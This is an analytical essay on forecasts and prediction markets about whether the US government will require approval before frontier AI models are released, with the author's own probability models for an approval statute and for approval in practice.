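Metaculus is a website where people forecast for reputation, not money. In June 2025, 18 forecasters on its question *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance of "formal veto power on the deployment of frontier AI before 2028". By November, the question had 72 forecasters and the forecast was still 10%.

A broader Metaculus question covers any "federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" before 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. Forecasters put the chance at 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). By October it was 25%, according to *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, a question by the user sandman (2025). On sandman's question, 49 forecasters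 gave a 60% chance that some developer would release a frontier model in 2029 without an outside evaluation of its dangerous capabilities. They evidently didn't expect mandatory testing to cover every release, even a year after the later of the two deadlines used here.

The highest probability for a licence requirement comes from Manifold, where people bet play money. In April 2026 its market *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* stood at 44%, with 22 traders and a deadline of "by 2028". A related market put the probability of testing and evaluation requirements at 82%.

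The best-designed survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and closed two days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Panellists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought companies' self-restraint would make government action unnecessary.

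Several markets covered only 2026. The largest group, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, gave 21% in late July, after both of the June interventions. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a play-money copy of the question, was at 26% in May. Under the rules listed there, one new safety requirement on any private developer would be enough, such as a duty to report incidents. Requiring approval before release would be a much bigger step, so the chance of that becoming law in 2026 must have been well below 21%.

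People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, where the price of a contract that pays a dollar is roughly the market's probability. Kalshi's contract on AI regulation becoming law by 1 January 2027 fell from 32% in March (Solflare, *Will AI regulation become law in 2026*) to 17% in early June (ClearMarket, *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026*). Its rules are broad enough that a ban on using chatbots for one kind of customer service could qualify. Polymarket's version also counts both restrictions on use and bans on release. It rose ten points in a week to 27% in late April (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*) and had 597 traders by June (Struct, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*).

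### How wording changes the answer

The gap between 82% for testing and 44% for a licence on the same site is reasonable, because a company can take a compulsory test and then release the model whatever the result. The gap between 44% for a licence to develop a model and 10% for a veto over its deployment is harder to defend. If a company needs permission to build a model, officials can normally prevent its release too, so the licence should be no more likely than the veto by the same date. Some licences might cover a company rather than each model, and the two deadlines may differ by a year, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of 34 points. The small number of traders probably explains more of it, and the 10% deserves more weight.

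Whether a restriction has to be legally binding also matters. In June 2026, Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* stood at 40%, and its rules exclude a company that gives in to an informal request. Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release*, which concerned "demands" by the US government, stood at 20%. The market requiring a mandate was twice as high, which is odd because officials can make a demand much more easily than they can issue a binding order. Its inclusion of xAI and foreign governments could explain some of the difference, but one market had five traders and the other had four, so the difference may mean nothing. Days later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which fits the market on demands but not the one on mandates.

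The timing of a restriction can also determine how a forecasting question resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order against Fable 5 didn't count because the model was already public, and said it would watch what happened to GPT-5.6. Fable's withdrawal would have counted under the rules of a Polymarket contract about removing public access to a model. By early July that contract covered only "another" major model, and Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026* (2026) listed it at 44%, with just $5,500 traded.

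A few days' difference in timing can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. Polymarket ran a contract on whether Trump would create a federal review process for new models by 31 May 2026. According to the tracking site Struct, 668 traders took part, and the price of a "yes" was a tenth of a cent near the end. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order would probably have qualified, because the contract's rules didn't require the review to be compulsory. Traders who had judged the policy correctly lost their money because the order came two days after the deadline.

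The table shows how the June events bear on each question. Some of the answers are judgements, because the people who run a market decide how to apply its rules.

| Question | Latest value | Participants | Would the June 2026 events have made it a yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal veto over deployment before 2028 | 10%, November 2025 | 72 | Probably not; the executive order disclaimed licensing and the directive restricted foreign access |
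| Mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 | 25%, October 2025 | Not listed | No; the review in the June order is voluntary |
| Licence to develop by 2028 | 44%, April 2026 | 22 | No; Lutnick's licence was for foreign access to a finished model |
| US, UK or EU restricts an initial release by 2028 | 25%, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | Fable no; GPT-5.6 perhaps |
| New safety requirement by statute or executive order in 2026 | 21%, late July 2026 | 820 | No; the forecast was still open weeks later |
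| Law requires OpenAI or xAI to restrict a model before 2027 | 40%, June 2026 | 5 | No; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| OpenAI delays or withdraws a model over US demands in 2026 | 20%, June 2026 | 4 | Probably yes, because of GPT-5.6 |
| Government removes another major model in 2026 | 44%, July 2026 | Thinly traded | Fable fits the rules but came too early |

A binding agency rule would fall between these categories. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026* would resolve to yes on either a statute or a final rule covering models with Mythos-like abilities, but explicitly excluded the June 12 directive. In June, the market was at 35% with seven traders. One of them, apparently a bot, put the chance at 15–18% and gave a statute only about 3%, so most of its estimate must have come from a rule. That makes sense for a short deadline, because an agency can issue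 a rule without 60 Senate votes.

Prices can also jump without much reason. On 5 May, Kalshi's contract on Trump ordering a review of models before release, with a deadline at the end of 2026, went from 37% to 66%, then fell to 48% the next day. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models* (2026) had it at 55% on 9 May, after only about $2,500 of trading. A different Manifold market, *When will a national law be in force in the US*, had four traders and gave inconsistent probabilities. It gave a 69% chance that a national law with safety requirements would be in force before 2029 and 66% for before 2030, although any law in force by the earlier date would also count for the later one.

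### The chance of an approval statute

A bill has to get through several stages, so its chance of becoming law is the product of the chances at each stage, assuming it got through the ones before. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used the same sequence in a question about AI legislation in 2025, which required passage by both chambers and then a signature or an override. For an approval requirement there is one more condition, because Congress might pass an AI law without one:

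chance of an approval statute = V × P × S × A

- V is the chance that both chambers hold a final vote on a frontier AI safety bill before the deadline.
- P is the chance that both then pass the same text.
- S is the chance that Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto.
- A is the chance that the resulting law makes developers wait for the government's approval.

The first three inputs cover any serious frontier safety bill, including one that only requires audits. Estimating them for an approval bill alone and then multiplying by A would count the difficulty of approval twice.

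A vote is more likely in the next Congress than in this one. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to set up guardrails quickly, and AI has become an issue in their leadership contest. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to be majority leader, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". But enthusiasm in November doesn't guarantee a vote. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. New committee chairs will also want time to write their own bills.

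Passage depends mostly on Republican senators. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, and they would then need at least four Republicans to end debate. The obvious concession to offer them is an override of state AI laws, but the leading bills no longer include one. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that some senior Republicans thought even the three-year override in the June draft was too narrow.

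Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Even if Democrats had 56 Senate seats and all voted to override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republicans to join them. But S should be higher than Trump's general attitude suggests, because it applies only to a bill that has already passed. Few Republican senators would help pass a bill they expected their own president to veto, so a bill that reached Trump would probably be one the White House could accept.

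The approval clause is the hardest part. Among the leading proposals, only the MONITOR Act clearly requires approval, and the people who will set the Senate's agenda are asking for other things. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers. Mandatory evaluation can leave the release decision with the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. This framework is at level 2 on the ladder, which is notice and a fixed wait. If Congress enacted it, many news outlets would report that the government had begun vetting AI models, but the legal question would still resolve as no.

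The percentages in the next table, except those in the last two rows, are the author's judgements. In making them, the author assumed that AI will cause no major disaster before the deadline.

| Step | Before 2028, low | Before 2028, high | Before 2029, low | Before 2029, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V: both chambers vote | 25% | 55% | 40% | 75% |
| P: both pass the same text | 40% | 65% | 50% | 75% |
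| S: signature or override | 50% | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| A: the law requires approval | 5% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Any frontier safety law (V × P × S) | 5% | 25% | 10% | 42% |
| Approval statute (V × P × S × A) | 0.25% | 5% | 0.5% | 10.5% |

For example, the high case for the end of 2028 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.105. The low and high cases set every input to its lowest or highest value, so the true probability is more likely to be toward the middle of the range than near either end.

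These results are compatible with the 10% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave a formal veto before 2028. Their question could resolve as yes if officials merely gained a formal power to block releases, perhaps even through an agency rule.

The next table shows how much the result changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the other three stay fixed.

| Input changed | Result before 2028 multiplied by | Result before 2029 multiplied by |
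|---|---|---|
| V: a vote | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| P: passage | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| S: signature or override | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| A: approval clause | 4 | 5 |

The approval clause affects the estimate most under both deadlines. With every other input for the end of 2028 at its high value, lowering the clause's chance to 5% cuts the result from 10.5% to 2.1%. A forecast should therefore move more on news that a bill with Republican sponsors includes a clause that a developer "may not release" a model without approval than on news that the Senate has scheduled a vote on an AI bill.

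### What a disaster would do to the estimate

Multiplying the four inputs gives a poor estimate if a single event could raise all of them. A disaster could prompt a quick vote, persuade reluctant senators, make a veto embarrassing, and turn a bill that requires testing into one that requires approval.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a rough way to allow for this. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Spreading that probability evenly over the years to 2031 gives roughly 7% between now and the end of 2028.

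The author also assumes that such an event would give an approval statute a 25% chance of passing before the deadline. This allows for disasters that come too late for Congress to act, and for laws that respond without requiring approval, as two of the three statutes that followed a shock in the historical cases did. The low case for the end of 2028 then becomes 0.93 × 0.5% + 0.07 × 25%, or about 2.2%. The high case rises only from 10.5% to 11.6%. So for someone who expects little from ordinary politics, most of the remaining chance comes from a disaster.

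### Enacted is not the same as in force

If Trump signed an approval law in July 2027 with the 18-month delay that applies to most of the SAFE outline, it would take effect in January 2029. Congress would have enacted the requirement before both deadlines, but no company would have had to seek approval by either.

| Delay after signing | Last signing date to be in force before 2028 | Last signing date to be in force before 2029 |
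|---|---|---|
| None | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| 6 months | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2028 |
| 12 months | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2027 |
| 18 months | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

If a law takes effect one year after it is enacted, it must be enacted by the end of 2027 to be in force by the end of 2028. The estimate for that earlier deadline, 0.25% to 5%, then applies, which halves the chance at the high end. With an 18-month delay, the next Congress would have less than six months to enact the law, and the chance would be lower still.

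Agencies also miss deadlines. In March 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and the agency in charge missed the October 2025 deadline for the main rule. An approval office would have to write a harder rule, so a bill's official start date is best treated as the earliest possible one. A short law requiring developers to wait for a named official's signature could start sooner, but it would give them little idea of how to get it.

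### The chance of approval in practice

The practical question needs a different calculation, because the practice may already exist. Approval could be in operation at a deadline in two ways. Developers might already be waiting for it and go on doing so, or they might start waiting between now and then:

chance of approval in practice = N × K + (1 − N) × B

N is the chance that leading American developers already normally wait for the government to agree before releasing frontier models. K is the chance that this practice, if it exists, lasts until the deadline. B is the chance that, if it doesn't exist now, it begins and is still in place at the deadline.

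The release record since July is limited evidence about N. Of nine releases, one (GPT-5.6) waited, one is unclear and seven are unexamined. Someone who initially treated every share of releases that wait, from none to all, as equally likely would give a 50% chance that most do, and would raise it to 75% after seeing one release wait. But GPT-5.6 was not a random draw from the nine, because it drew attention by being delayed and it predates the August framework. The author therefore puts N between 25% and 65%.

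A little more research could narrow that range considerably. The simple calculation would rise from 75% to 97% if three of the unexamined releases had also waited for assent, and fall to 19% if all three had gone ahead without it. This research could improve the estimate faster than better forecasts about Congress could, because the releases have already happened and people at the companies know whether they waited.

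K depends on whether the policy reverses. Trump could publish the August framework with a firm promise that developers may release a model after the 30 days. A court could rule against the use of export controls, or Congress could pass a law that prevents informal restrictions, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act might have done. Officials could also lose interest after a few uneventful reviews. But no new president takes office before either deadline, and several informal controls in the historical cases lasted for years.

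B has a lower probability because it requires a change from current behaviour. The most likely cause would be another forced withdrawal, or a serious incident after which companies didn't want to release anything without the government's backing. Some panellists expected industry to restrain itself, which is a reasonable argument against B, because officials have less to demand if developers already hold dangerous models back.

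The inputs in the table are again the author's.

| Input | Before 2028, low | Before 2028, high | Before 2029, low | Before 2029, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: developers already wait | 25% | 65% | 25% | 65% |
| K: the practice survives | 70% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| B: it begins later | 10% | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Approval in practice at the deadline | 25% | 69% | 24% | 66% |

The low estimate for the start of 2028 is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 25%. With every input at the middle of its range, the estimate is 47% for the start of 2028 and 44% for the start of 2029. The extra year roughly doubles the chance of a statute but hardly changes the overall estimate, because officials have more time to drop the practice as well as to establish it.

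The next table compares the inputs by varying one from low to high while holding the other two at the middle of their ranges.

| Input changed | Change before 2028 | Change before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| N: developers already wait | 24 points | 15 points |
| K: the practice survives | 9 points | 14 points |
| B: it begins later | 11 points | 14 points |

For the earlier deadline, what developers are doing now matters more than twice as much as anything officials might decide later. For the end-of-2028 deadline, the three inputs matter about equally, so signs of a policy change are nearly as important as evidence about past releases.
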